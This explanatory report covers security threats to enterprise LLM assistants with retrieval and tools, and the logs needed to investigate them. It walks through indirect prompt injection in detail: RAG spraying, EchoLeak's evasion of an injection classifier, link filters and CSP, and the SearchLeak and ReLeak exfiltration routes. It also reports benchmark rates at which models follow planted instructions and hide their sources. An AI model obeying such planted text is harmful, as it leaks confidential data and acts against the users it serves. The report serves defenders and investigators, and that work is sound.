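# Security threats to enterprise LLM applications with retrieval and tools, and the logs needed to investigate them

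## How an enterprise assistant with retrieval and tools handles a request

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what text should follow. On its own, it can only produce text. Companies make it more useful by building software around it that searches internal documents and mail, adds the results to the model's input, and carries out actions the model proposes, such as sending an email or changing a database record. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) define the system to be secured as the model, its prompts, the retrieval components, the tool interfaces, the monitoring and the human operators. They point out that the same string of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an application that can write to a database.

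Anyone investigating an incident in such an application has to work out which text reached the model, where that text came from, and what the software did with the model's output. Knowing the path a request normally takes makes this easier.

One invented example is a purchasing assistant at a manufacturing company. It searches supplier documents and staff mail, and it can read mail, send mail and update supplier records. It handles 50,000 requests a day. Each request involves three model calls and two tool calls, and each model call processes about 7,700 tokens (words or pieces of words). That comes to 150,000 model calls, 100,000 tool calls and roughly 1.16 billion tokens a day.

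### From login to prompt

Dana, a buyer, signs in with her company account and asks the assistant whether Northmoor Valves has confirmed the new delivery date for order 4471. If it has, she wants the assistant to enter the date in Northmoor's supplier record.

Her question goes to the orchestrator, the application code that assembles prompts, calls the model and runs the tool calls the model outputs. Information about order 4471 was not in the model's training data, so the orchestrator has to search a document store for text relevant to the request and place it in the model's prompt. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

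Long before Dana signs in, an indexing job splits every document and message into chunks, passages that the system indexes and retrieves as single units. In the service that OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide describes, a chunk is 800 tokens long by default and shares 400 tokens with the next one. A 4,000-token contract therefore yields nine chunks, and most of its sentences appear in two chunks each.

The job then computes an embedding for each chunk. As OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* explains, an embedding is a list of numbers, and a small distance between two such lists means that the texts are closely related. At search time the system computes an embedding $q$ for the question as well and compares it with the embedding $c$ of each chunk, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

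$$\cos(q,c)=\frac{q\cdot c}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

The retrieval guide gives an example using the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 shares no words with the question but scores 65% on cosine similarity. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on word overlap but only 28% on cosine similarity. A query can therefore retrieve a document because of its subject, even if the wording differs, so someone reading the query cannot easily guess which documents it retrieved.

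Several more steps determine which text reaches the model. OpenAI's service can rewrite the question into a better search query, restrict the search to files with certain attributes, and drop results below a score threshold. It returns 10 results by default and 50 at most. The file search tool in OpenAI's older Assistants interface also splits a complex question into several searches, reranks the results, and adds at most 20 chunks to the prompt. The retrieved chunks therefore often differ from the prompt-used chunks, which are the ones the orchestrator inserts into the prompt. For Dana's question, the search returns 20 chunks and the orchestrator inserts six.

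The orchestrator then assembles the prompt. It starts with the system prompt, which holds the company's standing instructions to the model, and adds descriptions of the available tools, any earlier turns of the conversation, the six chunks and Dana's question. At 800 tokens each, the chunks fill 4,800 of the 7,700 tokens, while Dana's question takes up about 30.

### The tool loop

One of the six chunks comes from a message that Northmoor sent last week, but the chunk breaks off before the date. The model therefore outputs a tool call, a structured request to read from or act on another system. The call names the mail-reading tool and gives the message's identifier.

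The tool call has no effect in the mail system until the application runs it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application takes the arguments from the tool call, runs the operation, and sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's response and the tool's result. It repeats this until the model's output contains no tool calls.

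In Dana's case, the second model call produces another tool call, to write the date into the supplier record. The orchestrator runs the update and reports success to the model. The third model call produces a sentence that appears on Dana's screen. Each new request to the model repeats what came before, so the prompts for the second and third calls both contain the full text of Northmoor's message.

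Anthropic runs the code for web search and a few other tools on its own servers, so the orchestrator does less and has less visibility into what happens. Several searches can finish before the application receives a response, which lists the searches and their results.

Many companies now connect models to tools and data sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, instead of writing a separate connector for each tool. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, its clients and servers. The host is the application, including the orchestrator. It keeps the conversation, handles the user's consent and enforces security policy. It creates one client for each server, and each server offers a narrow service such as mail or a database. By design, servers receive only the context they need and cannot read the whole conversation. This helps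 confidentiality, but it also means that the mail server's own log can show that someone fetched Northmoor's message, while Dana's question and the chunk that led to the fetch exist only on the host's side.

### Why instructions and data arrive as one text

Developers write the model's input as a list of messages, each with the role of system, user or assistant. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows how software converts this list into a single sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking where one speaker stops and another begins. A model learns these markers in training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers, even though both chat models were built on the same base model.

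A database works differently. When the orchestrator updates the supplier record, it can send a parameterized query:

```
UPDATE suppliers SET delivery_date = ? WHERE supplier_id = ?
```

The database works out the structure of the command from this template and treats the values only as data. If an attacker puts a database command in the date field, the database cannot run it and either rejects it or stores it as text.

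David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that inside an LLM "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can label a passage as data and train the model to respect the label, but no component guarantees that it will. He calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that a less privileged outsider can manipulate it into using its privileges.

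Measurements inside models support him. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker around each token from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then took a conversation about gardening, removed its markers and labeled all of it as user text. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, writing style outweighed that label. The parts written in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning at 85% on average, and as user text at 2%.

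Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot. Inside the model every token becomes a list of numbers, and the word "send" becomes the same list whether the company or a stranger wrote it. Suppose an ideal observer has to judge from these internal representations whether a piece of text is trusted, with both cases equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

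$$P_e^{\star}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of trusted and untrusted text lie. It is 0 when the two distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a distance of 0.9 the observer still errs 5% of the time.

The overlap is obvious for single words taken straight from the vocabulary. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that it persists in the later layers, where each representation also reflects the surrounding text. Those later layers are the ones that matter for a tool call. The theorem is also about perfect prevention, so it leaves open how rare failures could become. The list of designs it does not cover may be its most useful part for a builder. One of these is a policy engine outside the model that decides whether a tool call may run, which lets the orchestrator enforce a boundary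 that the prompt lacks.

Researchers are still trying to build a separation between instructions and data into the prompt. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes training a model on prompts in which each instruction and piece of data has its own typed, numbered block, and the model is supposed to follow only the instructions named in an explicit call. Training steers the model toward that rule, but this is weaker than the guarantee a database provides. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation of instructions from data as an open research problem and adds that solving it would not be enough, because false data can corrupt a tool call's arguments without containing any instructions. For example, if Northmoor's message gives the wrong date, the assistant will record that date.

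### Outside text, borrowed permissions and ways out

The table lists the purchasing assistant's steps and includes the mail-sending tool, which Dana's request did not need. It has no row for the model's own permissions because the model has none. The orchestrator performs every action using either Dana's permissions or the application's.

| Step | Whose permissions | Text from outsiders | Where data can leave |
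|---|---|---|---|
| Indexing, in advance | An application account that reads all supplier files and mailboxes | Supplier documents, incoming mail | The provider that computes embeddings |
| Question | Dana's | Anything she pastes in | None |
| Search | Dana's, applied as a filter on the results | Chunks of supplier documents and mail | The embedding provider, which receives the query |
| Model call | The application's key for the model API | Everything above, now in the prompt | The model provider |
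| Read mail | Dana's | Full text of incoming messages | None directly; the result goes into the next model call |
| Update supplier record | The application's database account | Values copied from messages or documents | Any system or supplier portal that displays the record |
| Send mail | Dana's | Passages quoted from earlier text | Any address in the world |
| Answer on screen | Dana's browser session | Whatever the model repeated | Web addresses in links, or in images the browser loads |

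Filtering by the user's permissions is standard in commercial products. Microsoft states in its description of Microsoft 365 Copilot that the assistant reaches only the mail, chats and documents that the signed-in user may open. This prevents Dana from using the assistant to read colleagues' files that she isn't allowed to open. The filter doesn't check who wrote the content, so the assistant can still retrieve Northmoor's message, which Dana is allowed to read but an outsider wrote.

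In the supplier-record row, the database receives the update from the application's account, which can change any supplier's record. The orchestrator therefore has to check whether Dana may change this one. If it doesn't, the database will accept the update even if she lacks permission.

### What a web server log leaves out

Most companies already log requests to their web applications. The Common Log Format, which Apache documents for its web server, puts each request on one line. Dana's might look like this:

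```
10.4.2.17 - dana [03/Nov/2026:09:14:07 +0000] "POST /assistant/chat HTTP/1.1" 200 1843
```

A web server log records the user's network address and user name, the time, the request, a status code (200 means success) and the size of the reply in bytes. For an ordinary web page, an investigator can work out much of what happened from these fields, because the same request to the same code usually does the same thing.

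Suppose instead that Northmoor's message had contained wording that led the model to email a confidential price list to an outside address. The log line would be almost the same, because the server would still have received a request from Dana and answered it successfully. According to a post on Microsoft's Defender for Cloud blog, a single LLM request carries the user's prompt, a system prompt that logs often omit, the conversation history and the retrieved documents.

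Performance monitoring has the same limitation. Microsoft's security blog describes a compromise in which untrusted content enters an agent's trusted context while every health metric "stays green", because no component has failed. According to the post, nobody can detect or reconstruct the compromise without a record of how the application assembled the context at each step.

Keeping only the final answers would be of limited use. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a correct answer does not show which evidence supported it or whether the tool calls were justified. The paper also distinguishes influence from support, since a tool's output can affect a decision without being a good reason for it. If Dana's assistant enters the right date, the answer alone cannot show whether the date came from Northmoor's message or from an old contract with the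 same date.

An investigator needs a linked record of the steps in a request, and software engineers already have a format for one. A trace is the record of a whole request, and a span is the record of one step in it. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for these records, and its *Traces* describes how they are linked. All spans of a request share a trace ID, and each span also has its own ID and the ID of its parent, the step that started it. The root span, which covers the whole request, has no parent. Services pass these IDs along when they call one another, so spans from different machines can still be linked. Dana's request would produce at least seven spans: the root, one for the search, three for model calls and two for tool calls. At 50,000 such requests a day, that is at least 350,000 spans. This structure alone does not reveal misuse, because OpenTelemetry leaves a span's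 status at "Unset" whenever the step finishes without an error, even if the step sent an email to the wrong person. The application therefore has to record the email's recipient and text as well.

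## Mapping the entry points and sorting the threats

Someone building the logging has to choose what to record before an attack happens. A threat map helps with that choice. It shows how an outsider's text could travel through the application and cause harm, and every step on such a path is an event worth recording. Drawing the map takes five steps:

1. List every source of text that can reach the prompt.
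2. Rate each source by who can write to it.
3. List what each step of a request can read and what it can change.
4. List the exits, meaning every place where data can leave.
5. Join the entries to the exits, and keep each path that the software allows.

### Who can write what the model reads

HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* lists wiki pages, issue titles, tool responses, images and lines in long-term memory among the inputs that reach a model the same way a typed question does. The list of entry points therefore has to include text that no user ever sees.

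The purchasing assistant has seven sources. A simple scale for rating them is 0 for developers whose changes go through review, 1 for any employee, 2 for a known outside organization and 3 for anyone in the world. Text also moves between sources, so it isn't enough to ask who writes to a source directly. Let $d(s)$ be the rating of the direct writers of source $s$, and let $t\to s$ mean that text from source $t$ can end up in $s$. The overall rating is then

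$$r(s)=\max\Bigl(d(s),\ \max_{t\to s} r(t)\Bigr)$$

In words, a source is as untrusted as the least trusted text that can reach it.

| Source | Direct writers | $d$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developers | 0 | 0 |
| Tool descriptions | Developers, or the outside operator of an MCP server | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 |
| User's question | Any signed-in employee | 1 | 3 |
| Earlier turns of the conversation | The employee and the model | 1 | 3 |
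| Supplier documents | Suppliers, through a portal | 2 | 2 |
| Mail | Anyone | 3 | 3 |
| Supplier records | Buyers and the assistant | 1 | 3 |

Tool results don't need their own row because their text comes from mail or supplier records. The records get a 3 because the assistant copies values into them from mail. A free-text notes field can contain an instruction or a wrong date. Restricting a field to dates keeps out instructions, but the date can still be wrong.

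The user's question also gets a 3, since people paste in text that others wrote. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* (2026), from a security consultancy, describes a less obvious way for others' text to enter the question, which Microsoft researchers found. Websites had added "Summarize with AI" links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, such as an instruction to remember a particular company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. In a log, this text would look like the user's own question.

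### Joining entries to exits

The table of the assistant's steps in the previous section covers steps 3 and 4. Dana is allowed to open confidential price lists, so any path through search can pick up private data. The paths below are some of those that connect the sources to the exits.

| Path | Untrusted text | Private data | Way out | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail → search → model → send mail | Yes | Yes | Yes | The assistant mails a price list to a stranger |
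| Incoming mail → search → model → answer on screen | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the browser loads images from any site | An image address carries prices to the attacker's server |
| Supplier document → search → model → supplier record → portal | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the portal shows free-text fields | A supplier reads a competitor's prices |
| Incoming mail → search → model → supplier record | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | The company pays an invoice into the attacker's bank account |
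| Incoming mail → search → model → repeated tool calls | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | The company's model bill rises |

An attacker can steal data through a path that combines untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three blocks that path but not others. If the company removed the tool that sends email, data could still leave through an image address, which is how the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot worked.

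The bank account path can lead to payment fraud without any data leaving the system, so a map that covers only data theft would miss it. Step 5 also has to connect entry points to harmful changes, not just to exits.

If the company keeps the mail tool but allows it to send only to addresses in the supplier records, that appears to stop the tool from emailing strangers.

### Eight classes of threat

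The paths fall into classes according to where the attack enters and what it achieves. Each class leaves the investigator with a different question.

| Class | Definition | Entry point and effect | Question for the investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | A user types instructions that make the model act against the developers' intent | User's question; disclosure or an unwanted action | Did the user write this text, and did anything real come of it? |
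| Indirect prompt injection | An attacker puts instructions in content the model will read as data | Mail, documents, tool results; data theft or an unwanted action | Which item held the instructions, and who put it there? |
| Corpus and memory poisoning | An attacker adds or alters stored content so that it changes later outputs | Document store or memory; false answers, repeated injection | When did the content enter, and which requests have used it since? |
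| Retrieval beyond the user's permissions | Search returns chunks that the user may not open | Permission filter; disclosure | What could this user open at that moment, and which chunks went beyond it? |
| Tool misuse | The model outputs a tool call that neither the user nor the company wanted | Any text in the prompt; changed records, sent mail | Who authorized the action, and where did its arguments come from? |
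| Stolen credentials | An attacker uses a valid password, session or key | Login or API; any effect open to the account | Which requests came from the attacker and which from the owner? |
| Compromised components | An attacker alters a package, model or tool server that the application relies on | Installation or update; theft or control of the host | Which version ran for each request, and what could it reach? |
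| Cost and availability attacks | An attacker makes the application spend money or stop responding | Requests, retrieved content or stolen keys; a large bill or an outage | Which caller or content caused the consumption? |

Some incidents belong to two classes from the start. MITRE D3FEND's *RAG Poisoning* reproduces the definition from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. That definition covers planted documents that can contain false information, malicious instructions, or both. If a supplier uploads a contract with hidden instructions, the investigator has to find out who wrote them and which later requests retrieved the contract.

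Planted text can take effect long after it enters a system. ATLAS has a separate entry for injections triggered by a user's action or another event. According to MITRE D3FEND's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application*, malicious prompts can stay on a victim's system for a long time and affect several users and AI tools. Investigators therefore have to look for the entry point further back than the request that caused the harm.

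### Direct injection

The damage from direct injection depends largely on whose permissions the tools use. A manipulated search that runs with an employee's permissions returns only what the employee could already open, whereas an unchecked update through the application's account could change any supplier's record. The investigator also has to check whether a suspected leak contains real data. Intrinsec describes a demonstration in which the security company Resecurity gradually led a model into the role of an internal Linux support assistant, then asked it for the file that lists a machine's user accounts. The model had no access to such a machine and produced a realistic imitation of the file. The investigator therefore needs to compare any apparent leak with the tool results and the retrieved chunks used in the prompt for the same request.

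### Cost and availability attacks

A cost attack exploits the difference between what a request costs the sender and what it costs the company. Each model call repeats the text of the calls before it, so long tool loops become expensive quickly. If the initial prompt has $c$ tokens and each tool result adds $r$ more, then $n$ model calls process

$$T(n)=nc+\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,r$$

tokens. Suppose a planted message leads the purchasing assistant through 50 model calls, starting at 7,700 tokens and adding 1,000 each time. The total is 1.61 million tokens, about 70 times the 23,100 of an ordinary request, yet a limit on requests per minute counts it as one. For this reason the 2026 OWASP guidance recommends limits based on tokens, spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents, as Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports.

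Other attackers want the computing power. Pillar Security set up a decoy that imitated exposed AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in about 40 days, according to Intrinsec. The attackers tested what each server could do and resold access to it. An investigator can't tell from a rising bill alone whether the cause is stolen access, a runaway loop or ordinary growth in use, and needs token counts for each request, user and API key.

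### What OWASP, MITRE and NIST classify

OWASP, a non-profit foundation, publishes two lists of ten risks each. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, dated August 3, 2026, covers models used as components of an application. The list for agentic applications covers models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions. Its first edition is also labeled 2026, but OWASP published it on December 9, 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. Both lists apply to the purchasing assistant because it retrieves documents and acts through tools.

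MITRE ATLAS classifies what attackers do. Its July 2026 data release (MITRE ATLAS, 2026) lists 16 tactics, which are attackers' aims such as Initial Access, Persistence and Exfiltration, and techniques for achieving them. Each technique has a maturity label. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) uses the lowest label, "Feasible", for techniques that have worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" and "Realized" rank above it, and "Realized" means that attackers have used the technique in a real incident.

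*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025) is the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, according to the OECD's entry on *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026).

The next table gives the closest OWASP and ATLAS entries for the eight classes. The matches are approximate, and the ATLAS identifiers follow Intrinsec's mappings.

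| Class | OWASP LLM list, 2026 | OWASP agentic list, 2026 | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | AML.T0051.000 |
| Indirect prompt injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | AML.T0051.001 |
| Corpus and memory poisoning | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning; LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | AML.T0070 (documents); AML.T0080.000 (memory) |
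| Retrieval beyond permissions | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure; LLM09 | ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | AML.T0085.000 |
| Tool misuse | LLM03 Excessive Agency | ASI02 Tool Misuse | AML.T0053 |
| Stolen credentials | No entry of its own | ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | AML.T0012 |
| Compromised components | LLM04 Supply Chain | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | AML.T0010 |
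| Cost and availability attacks | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | No entry of its own | AML.T0034; AML.T0029 |

The remaining LLM entries are Misinformation (LLM07), Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08) and Improper Output Handling (LLM10). If the model invents a delivery date without any attack, OWASP still counts that as a risk under Misinformation, whereas ATLAS and NIST classify the acts of adversaries. An investigator who starts from ATLAS alone could spend days looking for an attacker when there was none.

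The schemes also divide agents' risks differently. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) argue in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* that indirect injection and memory and context poisoning cover every category on the agentic list that is specific to agents. They regard the other categories as either inherited from ordinary software, such as supply-chain compromise, or outside the application, such as social engineering. If they are right, a company should already have the security logs it needs for much of the agentic list, and can concentrate new logging on text entering the prompt and the memory.

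OWASP's ranking is less useful to an investigator than its definitions. For the 2026 edition, OWASP checked its community vote against 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and gave the vote three quarters of the weight. Invicti reports that prompt injection came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP says teams defend against injection so hard that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). The same gap would appear if companies had no record of the prompt and so never identified injection as the cause. The incident data can't distinguish between these explanations, and about one incident in seven lacked enough detail for OWASP to classify it.

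For threat modelling, the OWASP lists are good for checking a finished map for gaps, and NIST's categories help a team state what it assumes the attacker knows and can do. ATLAS suits incident reports better, because a report can list several techniques in the order the attacker used them. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight, to ATLAS techniques and drew their sequence. This helped the team identify techniques that attackers depend on, where a defender could interrupt several attacks at once.

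A report should state which ATLAS release it uses. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) says that MITRE moved to monthly releases in 2026 and that recent work added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general, also gained AI-focused techniques in October 2026, so the same act may now have an identifier in both catalogues.

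### When one incident belongs to several classes

The consultancy Intrinsec sorted 36 published cases into 12 classes. Tool abuse and supply-chain compromise had the most, with six each, and direct injection had one. These counts depend partly on how Intrinsec classified attacks that fit more than one class. In the case known as Clinejection, researchers showed that an injection in the title of a GitHub issue could make a coding tool's agent run commands, tamper with a build cache and expose the credentials for publishing the tool's software. Intrinsec files this case under tool abuse, although it begins as indirect injection and ends in a supply-chain compromise. Intrinsec also chose the cases for their relevance and counts a security company's experiment among the real incidents, so the totals are weak evidence of how often each attack happens.

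The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre allows for such overlap by telling responders to classify a report as one or more of five types: data exposure, prompt injection, tool abuse, output-handling exploit, or supply-chain problem. The classification is enough to choose a first containment measure, such as disabling a tool, but not to establish how one event led to the next.

For example, a rule lets the purchasing assistant send mail only to addresses in the supplier records. An attacker sends a message that appears to come from Northmoor and contains instructions to change the supplier's contact address. When Dana asks about an order, the assistant retrieves the message and updates the record. Two weeks later, another buyer asks it to send Northmoor the new price list. The assistant reads the address from the record, finds that the rule allows it, and mails the list to the attacker.

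The second request contains no malicious instructions. An authorized employee asked for a permitted action, and every step succeeded. Cai and colleagues describe the same separation in memory and context poisoning, where malicious content usually enters in one run of the application and causes harm in another. Dana's request and the other buyer's also have different trace IDs, so nothing in the traces connects them unless the supplier record stores the ID of the trace that last changed the address.

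## Instructions hidden in retrieved content

The message that changed Northmoor's contact address is an indirect prompt injection. The attacker only needs a way to get text into something the assistant searches, not an account at the company. Kai Greshake and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) credits Greshake et al. with showing that hidden text on a webpage could make a chatbot override its own rules.

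The attack takes four steps:

1. The attacker plants instructions where the assistant will search, for example in an email to Dana.
2. An employee makes an ordinary request, and the search returns a chunk of the planted text.
3. The model follows the planted text and outputs a tool call or an answer that the employee didn't ask for.
4. The orchestrator or the employee's browser carries it out, for instance by changing a record or by loading an image from an address that contains confidential data.

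For one planted message and one request, the probability that the attack succeeds is

$$p=p_{\text{retrieved}}\cdot p_{\text{followed}}\cdot p_{\text{effect}}$$

where each factor assumes that the step before it succeeded. Benchmarks usually put the malicious text directly in front of the model, so they leave out the first factor.

Attackers can do a lot to raise that first factor. A short email covers one subject, so only questions close to that subject will retrieve it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes a way around this that Ravia's team calls RAG spraying. The team wrote one long email with many sections, each with a heading on a different subject that employees ask about, followed by the same instructions. After indexing, each chunk matched a different kind of question. In the purchasing assistant, such an email of 8,000 tokens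 would yield 19 chunks, on subjects such as delivery dates, invoices and returns. The attacker needs only one of them to be among the six that the orchestrator inserts in the prompt.

The team also found that random character changes could lower the cosine similarity between a text and its altered copy to 0.7, so copies of one instruction could spread over even more subjects. The team didn't use this technique against Microsoft's product because they didn't know which embedding model it used.

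### Three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers have published three attacks, one of them with three variants, that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data.

| Attack and publication date | What the victim did | How the data left | Microsoft's fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 (CVE-2025-32711) | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Image address, forwarded by a Microsoft Teams service | May 2025 | None |
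| SearchLeak, June 2026 (CVE-2026-42824) | Clicked a link to a Microsoft site | Image address, forwarded by Bing | By June 2026 | None |
| ReLeak, December 2026: images (CVE-2026-124115) | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Image address, forwarded by Bing | November 15, 2026 | None |
| ReLeak: generated files (CVE-2026-124132) | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Link in a new file, opened by Microsoft's background processing | November 11, 2026 | None |
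| ReLeak: code (CVE-2026-78501) | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Direct connection from the code interpreter | September 17, 2026 | None |

Ravia's team at the startup Aim Security built EchoLeak by defeating several controls in turn. The first was a classifier meant to keep injected instructions away from the model. The team got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. The instructions were to add the most sensitive information in the model's context to a web address on the attacker's server.

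Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing links in Markdown, the formatting language that chat models use. Links written that way stayed in the answer, though the employee still had to click them. The team then switched to an image, which a browser loads automatically.

The attack had to get past the page's content security policy (CSP), a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but a Teams service was, and it would fetch any address that a request contained. The browser requested the image through the Teams service, which sent the data to the attacker, and the employee saw what looked like a broken image. Copilot normally cites its sources, so the planted text also instructed it never to refer to the email.

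A Microsoft spokesperson said that Aim had reported the problem before it affected customers (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). The repair took five months. Microsoft attempted a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded "Exploitation: none" in its June 14, 2025 assessment, which is included in the public vulnerability record (GCVE, 2025, *CVE-2025-32711*). Customers would have trouble checking for exploitation themselves, because the request that reached the attacker could come from Microsoft's servers and never cross their own networks.

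The attack described in Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) began with a link to Copilot's search page, which accepts a question as part of its web address. Copilot followed instructions placed in that question. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so filters that check a link's domain would not block it. Because the planted text arrived as the user's question, an investigator who searched only the retrieved chunks would not find it.

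Two more controls then failed. Copilot converted any HTML in an answer to plain text to make it harmless, but only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as the model produced it, and requested the image before this conversion ran. The CSP allowed images from Bing, whose image search fetches any image address it receives. The researchers gave Bing an address on their own server that contained the subject line of one of the victim's emails, and subject lines often include one-time login codes.

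The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft says it has no evidence of malicious use of the flaw. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but it scored only 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale because the victim has to click. Varonis has also reported a one-click leak in Atlassian's assistant, Rovo.

The team behind EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more attack variants on December 3, 2026, and describes them in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Each starts with an email that the employee never has to open. Microsoft's protections against injected instructions blocked none of them, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). One variant used Bing again, this time without requiring a click. Bing was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia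 published in 2025, so defenders had had more than a year to check what Bing would forward.

Another variant made Copilot save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with confidential data inside a link. Microsoft's background software later processed the file and contacted the link's address. In *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, Antipov (2026) reports that in tests the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. The most direct way to send data out was through Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python in an isolated environment. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic could enter or leave this environment, but the researchers sent data straight out of it. Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20, 2026, and knew of no affected customers when it published.

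### Planted instructions outside research

None of the Copilot reports identifies a victim, but people outside security research do plant instructions for models. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found that researchers from 14 institutions had hidden instructions in 17 preprints, in white or tiny text, telling AI reviewers to give favorable reviews. The "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found use the same entry point as SearchLeak.

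In both cases, the people who planted the text wanted to influence an assistant's judgment. This is easier than stealing data because the attacker doesn't need a way to send data out. A supplier could try the same on the purchasing assistant by hiding a recommendation for its own valves in a quotation. This comes close to corpus poisoning. Dana would see an ordinary-looking answer and might never report it.

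### How often current models follow planted instructions

The widest recent comparison is PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which covers 22 models. PromptArmor took realistic professional tasks from the GDPval set and inserted attacks based on ones its researchers had found in real products. For example, a model might have to analyze a bond portfolio while text in its working material is designed to make it leak data or install ransomware. Fixed checks determine whether the attack succeeded.

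Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rate, 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%. Their confidence intervals overlap, so their order is uncertain. The rate was 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% for Grok 4.5. PromptArmor ran each case five times, and the published percentages are all consistent with 210 runs per model, which would mean 42 cases.

PromptArmor sells AI security and advertises that its benchmark achieves leading success rates against the best models, so it has a commercial reason to pick attacks that work. The results are therefore better evidence of how models handle a capable attacker than of how they handle the average malicious email.

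Anthropic has the opposite interest, because it tests models that it sells. VentureBeat reports these results from the company's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Setting | Safeguards | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained coding environment | Off | 200 | 0% |
| Graphical interface, extended thinking | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface, extended thinking | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
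| Graphical interface, extended thinking | On | 200 | 57.1% |

The same model can look safe in one setting and unsafe in another, so a company can't assume that an attack success rate measured in one kind of application applies to another. The purchasing assistant reads mail and calls business tools, which is unlike either of the two settings Anthropic tested, so its developers would have to run their own test.

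Newer models do better on Anthropic's tests. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the June 2026 system card, gives a rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 in coding. The attacks adapted to earlier failures, and each scenario allowed 200 attempts. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. PromptArmor's 10.0% for the later Fable 5.2 suggests that a good score in coding may not hold in office work.

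### Why a low rate can still mean a breach

An attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P(n)=1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is $1-0.995^{200}\approx 63\%$. At 2.4%, the best rate in PromptArmor's comparison, 29 attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success.

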